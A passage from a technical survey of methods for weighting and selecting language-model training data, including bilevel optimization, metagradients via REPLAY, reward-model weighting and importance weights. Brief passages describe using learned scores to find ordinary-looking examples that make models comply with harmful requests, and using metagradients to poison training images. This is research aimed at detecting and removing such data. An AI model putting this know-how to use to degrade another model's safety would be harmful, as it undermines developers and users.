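The bracket measures how much worse the guided copy fits the training data than the best possible model, and a large $\alpha$ keeps this difference small. The slope with respect to the weight of source $k$ is $\alpha\,[L_k(\theta_V) - L_k(\theta_T)]$, where $L_k$ is the average loss on that source. A source tends to gain weight if training on the validation set makes the model better at predicting that source's data.

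This slope is closely related to the influence score. If both copies reach their minima and $\alpha$ is large, the guided copy differs from the plain one by about $-\frac{1}{\alpha}H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$. The loss difference multiplied by $\alpha$ is therefore close to the full influence score, including the effect of the inverse Hessian. In the example with points 1, 2 and 6, the plain copy has a fit of 3. With $\alpha = 10$, the guided copy has a fit of 2.91, and the scaled differences are −1.78, −0.87 and +2.77, compared with true influence scores of −2, −1 and +3.

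For a language model the match is less exact, because Pan and colleagues update each copy only once before they change the weights again. In theory, a larger $\alpha$ improves the approximation, but it also brings the copies closer together, so random differences between them matter more.

ScaleBiO saves memory by updating only a randomly chosen block of parameters at each step, so Pan and colleagues could use it on a 32-billion-parameter model with eight H100 processors. In a small test with GPT-2, they mixed 9,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data with 1,000 that had the same kind of instructions but answers from GPT-4. ScaleBiO learned to give more weight to the GPT-4 answers. Because the validation answers also came from GPT-4, the test shows that the method can pick out data from the same source as the validation set, but doesn't show that it can pick out data of higher quality.

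For mathematics, the data came from ten sources with 2.4 million examples in total, most with answers written by language models. Each method set the proportions of these sources in a training set of 20,000 examples.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Equal weights | 65.0% | 36.7% |
| | LESS | 71.6% | 38.9% |
| | ScaleBiO | 74.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Equal weights | 78.1% | 54.0% |
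| | ScaleBiO | 87.1% | 59.8% |

LESS ran out of memory on the larger model, so the only comparison there was with equal weights, which is a weak baseline because the ten sources included general chat and programming data. The learned weights differed considerably between model families, so a good mixture for one model may not suit another.

Source weights are too coarse for many problems with generated data. If one generator produced all the examples in a source, ScaleBiO can lower the weight of the whole source but can't give its correct answers a different weight from its wrong ones.

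### A network that predicts the weights

A network that predicts each example's weight from its text can make such distinctions without storing a separate weight for every example. It gives similar examples similar weights and can score text that was not in its training data.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a rating network with 50 million parameters. It gives each text in a batch a score $\phi(x)$, and a softmax converts the scores into weights:

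$$w_i = \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}}.$$

Calian and colleagues trained their rating network using its effects on eight language models, each with 400 million parameters. The models took two training steps on data weighted by the network's ratings. Calian and colleagues then differentiated the loss on held-out text through both steps to update the network. They restarted the models from time to time so that the ratings would reflect different stages of training.

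They then used the ratings to filter texts rather than weight them. The best filter removed 75% of the Pile, a varied and lightly cleaned text collection, but only 10% of C4, which had already been strictly filtered. Low-rated texts included badly scanned pages, lists of numbers and private encryption keys.

Filtering improved 73 of 84 results for new models of 50 million to a billion parameters. Filtering the Pile raised the largest model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, from 41.5% to 46.2%. At best, filtering reduced the computation needed to match a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text by 46.6%. But training the rating network took 58.4% as much computation as training one such model, so a developer would have to train at least two models to reduce total computation.

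Calian and colleagues suggest synthetic data as a promising use for their method but report no results on it. Their held-out text came from the same collection as the training text, so the network learned which texts help a model learn that collection faster. To correct for drift in a generated dataset, a developer would need held-out text written by people.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, kept the graded weights for the final training run. Their Data Weighting Model (DWM) has about 370 million parameters and reads eight examples together. Each example's weight depends on the other seven, so the DWM could in principle learn to give less weight to a near-copy of another example. They split training into five stages. After the first, they alternated between updating the DWM with one-step derivatives and training the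 language model with the DWM held fixed.

A 370-million-parameter language model trained on 30 billion tokens averaged 46.4% on nine tests with the DWM and 45.1% without it. Yu and colleagues then used the same DWM, without training it further, to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. This took about 9% more computation than ordinary training and raised the average from 47.6% to 48.7% on randomly selected data. On data that other methods had already selected, the gain was 0.7 points in one case and zero in the other. Differences this small could easily be noise, and scores rose on some individual tests and fell on others.

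### Choosing tokens during training

*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that makes a separate choice for every token. It builds on RHO-1, a 2024 method that trains a reference model on high-quality data and compares its loss on each token with that of the model being trained. RHO-1 keeps the tokens on which the reference model's loss is much lower, since the model being trained could still learn to predict them.

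RHO-1's reference model never changes, so the comparison becomes less useful as the model in training catches up. BLADE replaces the reference every 1,000 steps. It copies the current model, trains the copy for a few steps on both validation and training data, and scores tokens with it. Training uses the 60% of tokens in each batch with the largest difference in loss. The other tokens stay in the text as context but do not contribute to the loss. This applies ScaleBiO's comparison of plain and guided copies to tokens instead of sources.

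The experiments used mathematical web text for training and a set of worked mathematics problems for validation. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests and training time on eight H100 processors.

| Method | TinyLlama-1.1B | Time | Llama-2-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 16.7% | 5.2 h | 33.8% | 27.8 h |
| RHO-1 | 25.7% | 7.2 h | 41.1% | 35.7 h |
| BLADE | 29.7% | 8.2 h | 43.8% | 39.6 h |

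Both selection methods did much better than training on everything, and updating the reference added another 2.7 to 4.0 points. Part of the gain probably comes from the close similarity between the validation problems and the tests. When the target was general ability, TinyLlama averaged 51.7% with BLADE, 50.6% with RHO-1 and 49.9% with all tokens.

Token-level selection could suit generated data, because a mostly correct solution can contain one bad line. But BLADE's experiments selected from web text, and a token whose loss is hard to reduce is not necessarily wrong.

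### Why the usual objective fails for a network

Du and colleagues found that combining ScaleBiO's objective with a weighting network works badly. As training continued, the network gave almost every example a weight near zero and became worse at telling good data from bad.

They explain this by holding the two copies of the model fixed. Let $\Delta_i = \ell_i(\theta_T) - \ell_i(\theta_V)$ be the example's gap, the amount by which the guided copy's loss is lower. The network then minimizes

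$$-\frac{\sum_i w_i\Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

which is minus the weighted average gap. An example gains weight only if its gap is above the average, and the average rises as better examples gain weight. With gaps of 3, 2 and 0 and equal weights, the average is 1.67, so the example with a gap of 2 gains weight at first. Once the average passes 2, it starts to lose weight, although it is just as useful as before. The objective is best when the example with the largest gap has all the weight.

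The proof depends on the copies staying fixed. In a full solution of the bilevel problem, changing the weights would change the model and therefore the gaps. This is why the point 6 keeps some weight in the best solution to the earlier example. Du and colleagues nevertheless saw similar behaviour when they trained the copies and the network together.

The objective also makes the network more likely to rely on superficial clues. It keeps pushing the network towards a feature that correlates with the gap even after the network has learned that feature, so the network learns too little about harder features. To test this, Du and colleagues mixed harmful examples with mathematics problems and added an artificial clue, which they reversed in new data. Late in training, a network using the usual objective classified 84.7% of the familiar examples correctly but 46.3% of the new ones.

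Their repair, called TESS, trains the plain copy and the guided copy one after the other, without sample weights. It then freezes both, computes every example's gap, and trains the network to predict the gaps with a squared-error loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(s(x_i)-\Delta_i\big)^2.$$

Each example has its own target, so examples no longer compete. The pressure to use an easy feature also fades as the network's predictions improve. In the test with the reversed clue, accuracy on new examples rose to 85.0%.

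A gap is roughly a negated influence score divided by $\alpha$, so TESS in effect trains a network to predict influence scores. Like ordinary influence scores, the gaps do not reflect redundancy.

Du and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 examples from the Tulu V2 instruction data, then used the network to select subsets of different sizes from the full set of 197,000. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these subsets, and the table gives the averages across sizes.

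| Selection method | GSM8K (mathematics) | Codex (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.2% | 27.9% |
| LESS | 21.3% | 26.6% |
| RDS+ | 20.9% | 28.2% |
| ScaleBiO objective, one weight per example | 17.1% | 26.4% |
| ScaleBiO objective, network | 18.4% | 26.6% |
| TESS | 23.9% | 29.1% |

The gain is clear in mathematics but small in programming. TESS took 13.4 hours to train, compared with 59.8 hours for learning a separate weight for every example in the full set. It also used 17% less memory.

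Du and colleagues also tried to find ordinary-looking examples that make a model less safe. They trained the network on one instruction dataset, used the network to pick 1,000 examples from another, and fine-tuned three models on those examples. The models complied with 48.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23.9% when the network was trained with the ScaleBiO objective instead. A developer could use the network's scores to remove such examples.

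The network's predictions were also more useful than the gaps it learned from. When Du and colleagues ranked examples directly by their gaps, the rate for one model was 41.0%, compared with 59.2% when they ranked the same data by the network's predictions. They suggest that the network averages out noise by learning what examples with large gaps have in common. Both experiments used the scores to select examples, so they do not show that the scores would make good graded weights.

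### Short-horizon bias

An example that helps with the next step may not help the final model. In the cycle at the start of this section, the point 6 got the largest weight because the fit was still far below the target. If the developer kept those weights of 1.11, 1.22 and 1.66 and trained to the end, the fit would settle at 3.39 and the validation loss would be 0.96, compared with 0.5 without weighting. Continuing to update the weights would eventually correct this, because training on the 6 starts to raise the validation loss once the fit passes 2. That correction may not happen for a language model that trains for only one epoch.

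The bias also depends on curvature. Suppose that an example keeps a slightly higher weight for $T$ steps of size $\eta$. In a direction with constant curvature $h$, this moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, two steps give a factor of about 0.02 whether the curvature is 1 or 0.001. After a long run, the factors are 1 and 1,000 respectively. A method that uses only two steps therefore greatly underestimates slow, lasting changes in flat directions. LiSSA has the same problem when it runs for too few iterations.

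Yu and colleagues found some evidence of this bias. When they used the DWM from the last stage throughout training, the language model improved quickly at first but ended up worse than one whose DWM changed from stage to stage. The late DWM favoured text that required expertise, and they think this made the training data too uniform. Using a DWM from an early stage throughout also gave a worse final model. Updating the weights during training helps, but each update is still based on only the next step.

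Calian and colleagues tried looking ahead one, two, four and eight steps, and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. This is weak evidence that the horizon doesn't matter, because even eight steps is a tiny fraction of the 48,000 for which their billion-parameter models trained. Testing a much longer horizon requires differentiating through thousands of steps, or through the whole run.

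## Differentiating through the whole training run

The metagradient is the derivative of the trained model's validation loss with respect to each sample weight, taken through every update of the training run. It accounts for Adam's running averages, the order of the data and the learning rate at each step, and it doesn't assume that the model has reached a minimum. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computed it exactly for fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters.

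### Working backward from the final model

Let $s_t$ be the state of training before step $t$. With Adam, the state consists of the model's parameters and two running averages for each of them. One training step turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$, where $w$ contains the sample weights. After $T$ steps, the metagradient is

$$\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(s_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

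The second factor is the immediate effect of the weights on one update. The first is the effect of the resulting state on the final loss. At the end of training the first factor is the ordinary validation gradient, and each earlier value follows from the one after it:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}.$$

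For SGD, each backward step multiplies this vector by $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian on that step's batch. The slope for an example is the sum, over the steps that trained on it, of $-\eta_t$ times the dot product of the vector and the example's gradient. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the examples.

In the example with the points 1, 2 and 6, a single trial step from a fit of 0 made all three points look helpful. After 20 such steps the fit is 2.998, and differentiating through all of them gives slopes of −0.66, −0.33 and +1.00, almost the same as the influence function's −0.67, −0.33 and +1. If training stops after two steps, at a fit of 1.53, the metagradient shows that all three points are helpful, which is correct for this model because its fit is still below the target of 2.

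### Recomputing states with REPLAY

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. The simplest approach is to save every state during training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the parameters and Adam's running averages take 84 GB at four bytes per number, so a run of 4,096 steps would need 344 TB. Applying automatic differentiation to the whole run at once would take even more space, because the software stores the intermediate result of every operation. Engstrom and colleagues note that this would take terabytes even for a small model trained on handwritten digits.

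The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. Suppose a short run has nine states, numbered 0 to 8, and REPLAY splits it into three segments. The first pass trains the model and saves only states 0, 3 and 6. REPLAY then restarts from state 6, recomputes 7 and 8, and differentiates backward through that segment. It deletes the states it no longer needs, restarts from state 3 to recompute 4 and 5, and so on back to the start.

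In a longer run, each segment still has too many states to hold at once, so REPLAY splits it into $k$ smaller segments, and splits those again if necessary. It stores about $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training steps $1+\log_k T$ times in total. For the run of 4,096 steps, the choice of $k$ has the following effect:

| Method | States stored | Storage | Passes through the training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
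| Save every state | 4,096 | 344 TB | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k = 64$ | 128 | 11 TB | 3 |
| REPLAY, $k = 16$ | 48 | 4 TB | 4 |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 24 | 2 TB | 13 |

LoRA makes storage much easier, since only the trained parameters change. With the 80.7 million LoRA parameters of the video detector, a state takes about 1 GB, and saving all 4,096 would take 4 TB.

Recomputed states must match the original ones exactly, so the developer has to fix the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The passes in the table don't include the differentiation itself. Each training step contains a backward pass, and differentiating through that pass takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself. Engstrom and colleagues also had to use higher-precision arithmetic than usual, and they had no equivalent of FlashAttention, the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training.

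### Making training smooth enough

An exact metagradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite or gave no useful direction. A tiny change in the data can send training along a different path, so the metagradient at one set of weights may be a poor guide to the loss at a slightly different set.

They call a training procedure metasmooth if the slopes change only gradually as the weights change. To test this, they train three models, the second with a small change to the data and the third with twice that change. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. They then average the agreement across parameters, counting those that move further more heavily, to get a score from −1 to 1.

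For an image classifier, using a wider network, a smaller final output and a different position for the normalization layers made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. For language models, an important change was to add a small constant inside the square root in Adam. Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient. Without the constant, the derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero, so a parameter with tiny gradients can make the metagradient explode. A peak learning rate that was much too high or too low also made training less smooth.

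Weights learned with a smooth training procedure might not work with a standard one. The closest evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 2.5% of a set of training images so that a classifier trained on the set would be as inaccurate as possible. The altered images lowered accuracy from 92% to 78% with the smooth procedure and from 92.8% to 82.6% with a standard one, so most of the effect carried over.

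### Metagradient descent

Metagradient descent trains the model, computes the metagradient, changes the data weights and trains again. It follows the repeated small-step rule from earlier, but uses exact metagradients instead of influence scores. Metagradients can also serve as rewards for a generator, as in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026).

Engstrom and colleagues selected data by changing how many copies of each example the training set contained. They trained on the current set but added every candidate example, with a weight of zero, at one late step. The slope for each candidate showed whether a little more of it at that step would raise or lower the final loss. For a random fifth of the examples at a time, they added a copy if the loss would fall and removed one if it would rise. For instruction data, the late step was 150 steps before the end, so the backward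 pass covered only the last 150 steps. This saves a lot of computation, but it measures only the effect an example has late in training.

They used this method to choose from 270,679 instruction examples for Gemma-2B. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS and 41.2% for the full dataset. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it was 36.7%, compared with 35.2% for both alternatives. The difference on BBH is about 14 of 920 questions, so it could be due to chance. The method also had only 57 trusted examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. The loss on these fell faster than the loss on separate validation examples, a sign of overfitting.

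The gain was larger on DataComp, a competition to select training data for a model that matches images with text. In the competition's smallest version, which has a pool of 12.8 million candidate examples, the improvement over the previous best method was about as large as that method's improvement over using the whole pool.

### How well the slopes predict retraining

The metagradient with respect to the sample weights is the exact derivative that influence functions approximate, so we can use it to measure how much accuracy the approximations lose. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes it with REPLAY and tests it with the LDS, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of retraining.

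When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to fit them on the same graph.

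The comparison partly favors MAGIC, because every retraining run used the same starting parameters and data order as the original. MAGIC differentiates through that specific run, whereas EK-FAC does not take into account the path training followed. MAGIC's predictions are less useful if the developer plans to retrain with a new random seed. Averaging metagradients over several seeds would help, but each seed needs its own calculation.

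Accuracy also fell as the share of removed data rose from 1% to 20%. The metagradient is still a straight-line estimate, so even exact slopes leave the error that appeared when the worked example dropped the point 6. This error is larger for weighting than for random removal, because weighting changes thousands of weights in directions chosen for their combined effect. Metagradient descent therefore takes small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

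Ilyas and Engstrom report that in practice one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Each query, such as the loss on one test example, needs a separate metagradient. For a single query on the image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. With many queries MAGIC becomes the slowest of the three, because the time the other two take stays roughly constant. MAGIC is best suited to weighting, because the average loss on a validation set counts as one query, however many examples the set contains.

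### Many queries from a few replays

Some developers want separate scores for each validation example, for instance to see which training examples help with which kinds of question. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation this takes by calculating metagradients for combinations of validation examples.

Let $Y$ be the table of influences, with one row for each query and one column for each training example. It factors as $Y = V^\top J$, where the columns of $V$ are the queries' gradients and $J$ contains the derivatives of the trained parameters with respect to the sample weights. REPLAY normally starts from one column of $V$ and returns the corresponding row of $Y$. If it starts from a mixture $Vz$ instead, it returns the same mixture of rows, $z^\top Y$, with the same amount of computation.

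Suppose that two queries have influences of (1, 0, −2) and (3, 4, 0) from three training examples. One replay on their average returns only the average of these influences, (2, 2, −1). The best estimate of each query's influences along that direction is a multiple of this average, 4/9 for the first query and 14/9 for the second. The estimate for the first query is therefore (0.89, 0.89, −0.44), although the second training example has no influence on it. Each further replay adds a direction and improves the estimates.

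Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, showed that forward-mode differentiation can find the multiples without the unknown rows. It carries a derivative along as training proceeds, so it doesn't need to revisit states in reverse. One forward pass computes $J$ times the measured direction, and the product of that result with each query's gradient is the query's multiple.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reproduce $Y$ as closely as possible, so it concentrates on queries with large gradients. SPELL is designed to give every query equal importance, which works better for predicting how retraining affects each one. The table shows the average LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the training data removed.

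| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL clearly beats random mixtures, but using a fifth of the replays loses almost half of the accuracy. The language model was also small, with 92 million parameters and 2,048 training passages. A developer who wants only the average validation loss needs neither method, because the average is itself a mixture and takes one replay.

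### Weighting preference data

The most direct test of metagradient weights is the October 2026 study by Driss and colleagues. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and which developers use to train the chatbot itself. Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a label for the preferred one. If the model gives the two responses scores of $r_{\text{pref}}$ and $r_{\text{rej}}$, the loss is

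$$\ell = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{pref}}-r_{\text{rej}})}}.$$

A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693.

Driss and colleagues usually divided each run into ten segments. For the largest human-labelled set, a segment was about 120 steps long. They trained through one segment, computed the metagradient through it, updated the example weights and continued training the same model. At the end of the run they reset the model but kept the example weights. This gives ten weight updates per run instead of one, but it ignores an example's effects beyond its own segment. Very short segments, close to the one-step methods described earlier, made the results significantly worse. That is better evidence of short-horizon bias than the DataRater comparison, which stopped at eight steps.

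In the main experiment, the training data consisted of 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The target was a separate set of comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Qualified annotators had labelled some of these, and others came from checks of mathematical correctness. Driss and colleagues used 6,796 target examples to learn the weights and the same number for the final test.

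Weighting reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with about 0.68 for the unweighted model, which was barely better than guessing. The best selection method was TRAK, with 0.619 when it kept 90% of the data. At the same share, influence functions gave 0.627 and TracIn 0.643. The improvement over TRAK is modest in absolute terms, since a loss of 0.578 means that the model typically gives the correct preference a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for a loss of 0.619.

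Weighting also had the lowest loss on the three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. Each result for a selection method came from a single random seed, so gaps of this size are somewhat uncertain. The selection methods also differed from weighting both in using approximate scores and in keeping or dropping whole examples, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Testing graded weights based on TRAK scores would show how much of the gain comes from better slopes.

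When influence functions and TracIn kept only 10% of the data, the loss rose above 1.7, much worse than guessing. The preferred response was the shorter one in 80.6% of the pairs TracIn kept, compared with 40.3% in the full set. A reward model could learn from such data to favour short answers regardless of content, though Driss and colleagues did not test whether this caused the high loss.

### Human and synthetic labels

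Driss and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label the Arena comparisons, and it agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. Some disagreements are presumably human errors, since the human labels came from ordinary users with varying standards.

They then compared reward models trained on 45,000 human-labelled examples, on 110,000 different examples labelled by Gemini, and on the two sets together. The target this time was a set of Arena comparisons on expert-level prompts. Without weights, the human data alone gave the best reward model, and adding the Gemini data made it worse, although the training set became more than three times as large. With learned weights, the combined set gave the best result of all, and the Gemini data alone came much closer to matching the human data.

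This strongly supports weighting synthetic data, because the same examples hurt in one case and helped in the other. However, the test set had only 547 comparisons, and the experiment covers only one kind of synthetic data. Gemini supplied the labels but didn't write the prompts or responses for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that the weights can correct for repetitive text or drift in generated conversations.

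In a related experiment, the researchers added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These examples did the most harm when there was little human data. Weighting almost always undid this harm, and the weights of the flagged examples fell during training even though the method used no information about which examples were flagged.

### A weighting rule based on text

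A separate weight for each example can't apply to data that arrives later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that computes the weight from the text. A fixed model from OpenAI turns the prompt and each of the two responses into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The weight is

$$w_i = \log\big(1+e^{\,a^\top\phi_i+b}\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ contains all 4,608 numbers. The only quantities to learn are the vector $a$ and the number $b$, 4,609 parameters in total. The logarithm keeps every weight positive. The chain rule turns the slope for each example's weight into a slope for these parameters, so the rest of the method stays the same.

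On a training set of about 45,000 examples, this rule worked about as well as separate weights. But it only adds up contributions from the prompt and the two responses before the final logarithm, so it can learn that chemistry questions are useful or that a certain style is suspect. It can't easily represent that an answer is wrong for a particular question, because that depends on the question and answer together.

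The rule also worked on new data and larger models. Driss and colleagues learned it with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and the smaller training set, then applied it unchanged to all 155,577 human comparisons. Reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all did better with these weights than without any. Separate weights learned with the small model also worked for the larger ones when the training data was the same. This transfer could make the method practical for large models. Ten passes with the small model, each using four times as much compute as ordinary training, would use about as much compute as three training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data. If the rule is learned on the smaller dataset, the total falls to less than one run of the 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset.

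### Choosing the target

Because trusted examples are scarce, a developer has to decide whether to train on them or use them to learn weights. Driss and colleagues tried both with different amounts of trusted science and coding data. The best division used only 250 examples to learn the weights and added the rest to the training set. At each amount they tried, this gave a lower test loss than training on every trusted example.

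The target doesn't have to use the same loss as training. In one experiment, the aim was for a reward model's average scores to rank chatbots in the same order as human voters. Driss and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, using a smooth approximation of the ranks to make it differentiable. They repeated the test on nine different groups of chatbots left out when learning the weights. The median correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for the ordinary loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking. In a single comparison, training the reward model directly on the ranking measure gave a correlation of 0.33, against 0.54 for ordinary training. Metagradients can therefore optimize a goal that works poorly as a training loss.

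The weights can still overfit the target examples. With the full human dataset and the expert target, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while the loss on the target examples kept falling. The researchers used another 100 trusted examples to decide when to stop.

### Why a small target set might be enough

Driss and colleagues also prove three results about linear regression to explain how a few trusted examples can guide the weighting of a large dataset. In the first, half of the training labels are correct. The others have a small error whose sign depends on an irrelevant feature, like a systematic mistake by a synthetic labeller. More data doesn't help, because the error follows the same pattern every time. If the developer trains on everything and then fine-tunes on the trusted examples, some of the error remains, since there are too few to unlearn the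 false pattern. If they instead use the trusted examples to choose the best subset of the training data, the model's error approaches zero as the dataset grows, and four trusted examples are enough for the proof.

The second result is that if the wrong labels are far enough off, the best subset almost certainly contains none of them. In the third, every label is correct but the training inputs differ from the target inputs, and choosing a suitable subset still lowers the error.

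The proofs assume that the developer can compare every subset of the chosen size, which is impossible for a real dataset. They also depend on the model being simple. Only two of its coefficients matter, so even searching a huge number of subsets can't overfit four examples by much. A language model has far more ways to fit the quirks of a small target set, and the experiments show this overfitting.

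### Cost, independence and scale

Metagradient descent needs repeated training runs even for small models. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the 0.5-billion-parameter model took 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss of 0.635, the first point that no other method matched with less compute. Selecting data with TRAK takes less compute and gives part of the benefit. The extra compute makes more sense for a weighting rule that the developer will use many times, but a rule learned from one generator's text may fail when the developer switches to another generator.

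Nobody outside a small group of researchers has yet confirmed the main results. Andrew Ilyas co-wrote the papers on REPLAY, MAGIC, sketched metadifferentiation and preference data. The preference study has seven authors, who all list an affiliation with Arena, which supplied much of the data, or with Hiddenweights, a company that works on automating the design of training data and rewards. Both companies could profit from the method.

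The experiments also leave out supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, the most common use of generated text. Engstrom and colleagues selected instruction data for Gemma-2B, but the gains were small, and they used whole copies of examples instead of graded weights. Reward models are easier in one respect, since each example has a single label to get right, while a generated response can be good in one sentence and wrong in the next.

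There is hardly any evidence on large-scale pretraining of language models. Computing a single metagradient through such a run would take several times as much compute as the run itself, so developers would have to learn the data weights on a much smaller model. Driss and colleagues tested whether the weights transfer to a model 14 times as large, trained for one epoch on at most about 160,000 examples. In pretraining, the gap in both model size and data could be much larger, and the useful data weights might change as the model learns.

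## Weights from probability ratios, losses and similarity

Some methods set an example's weight from a quantity that is much easier to compute than a metagradient, such as the probability a model gives to the example's label, the model's loss on it, or the similarity of its text to trusted text. None of these quantities directly measures how training on the example would change the validation loss, so each method assumes that its quantity is related to that change.

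### The importance weight

Importance weights are an old statistical tool for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $P$ be the distribution of real examples and $Q$ the distribution of the generator's examples, where each example has a text $x$ and a label $y$. The expected loss on real data is

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,\frac{P(x,y)}{Q(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y).$$

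If each generated example has the weight $P(x,y)/Q(x,y)$, the weighted loss on generated data therefore equals the ordinary loss on real data, on average. The weight splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(x,y)}{Q(x,y)} = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\cdot\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}.$$

The first factor corrects for texts that the generator writes too often or too rarely, and the second corrects for its labels. Kuo and colleagues use only the second, assuming that the first is close to 1 because a good prompt can make the generator write realistic text. To get financial news, for example, they prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a journalist and gave it eight real examples.

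Suppose people label the review "It was fine" as positive 30% of the time, while the generator does so 60% of the time. The weight is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for a positive label and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for a negative one. If the generator labels 100 copies of this review, the 60 positive copies have a total weight of 30 and the 40 negative copies a total weight of 70, which matches the proportions in people's labels. But if the generator always chose "positive", there would be no negative copies to give more weight to.

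### Two checkers

The true probabilities are unknown, so Kuo and colleagues estimate them with two classifiers. Their method, IMP-Loss, has four steps:

1. Train a "quality checker" on 200 to 400 real examples. Its probability for a label, $\hat P'(y\mid x)$, stands in for $P(y\mid x)$.
2. Train a "diversity checker" on the generated examples. Its probability, $\hat Q(y\mid x)$, stands in for $Q(y\mid x)$.
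3. Run both checkers on every generated example and divide the first probability by the second to get the weight.
4. Train the final classifier on the generated data with these weights.

The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because the diversity checker needs a full training run of its own.

The following three examples show how the weights behave.

| Example | Quality checker | Diversity checker | Weight | Share of total weight |
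|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, probably correct | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Probably mislabelled | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2% |
| Probably correct, unusual for the generator | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 71% |

The weights favour the two examples whose labels look right, but one example has most of the weight, so the effective sample size is only about 1.7 out of 3. That example's weight is also sensitive to errors in its small denominator, the diversity checker's output of 0.2. If the output had been 0.1, the weight would have been 8 instead of 4. An error of the same size in the quality checker would have changed the weight only to 3.5 or 4.5.

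A wrong label can still get a large weight if the denominator is small. If the quality checker gives a label a probability of 0.1 and the diversity checker gives it 0.02, its weight is 0.1/0.02 = 5, even though both probabilities are low.

This variance can be severe in a large dataset. Suppose half of the real examples of some kind of text have a certain label, but only 1% of the generated ones do. Among 10,000 generated examples, 100 then have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average is correct, but the effective sample size is only about 400. Capping the weights makes the result more stable but brings back some of the generator's bias.

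Long responses make the problem much worse, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. For a response of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000 if each token is 5% more probable under the real distribution than under the generator's, and about 0.00004 if each is 5% less probable. Importance weights are therefore far easier to use with a single label than with a paragraph of text.

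### Which example helps the next step most

DIMP-Loss, the second method from Kuo and colleagues, does not need a diversity checker. It is based on a question close to the one behind influence scores: which generated example would make the real examples' labels most probable if the model trained on it next?

Let $X'$ and $Y'$ be the texts and labels of the small real dataset $D'$, and let $\theta_t$ be the current model. Answering the question directly would take a trial update for every generated example. Bayes' rule gives another expression for the same probability:

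$$P(Y'\mid X',\,\theta_t,\,(x,y)) = P(Y'\mid X',\,\theta_t)\;\frac{P(y\mid x,\,\theta_t,\,D')}{P(y\mid x,\,\theta_t)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every generated example, so only the ratio matters. Its numerator is the probability of the example's label after the model has learned from the real data, and its denominator is that label's probability under the current model. If learning the real data makes the generated example more probable, then learning the generated example makes the real data more probable, a symmetry that gradient products share.

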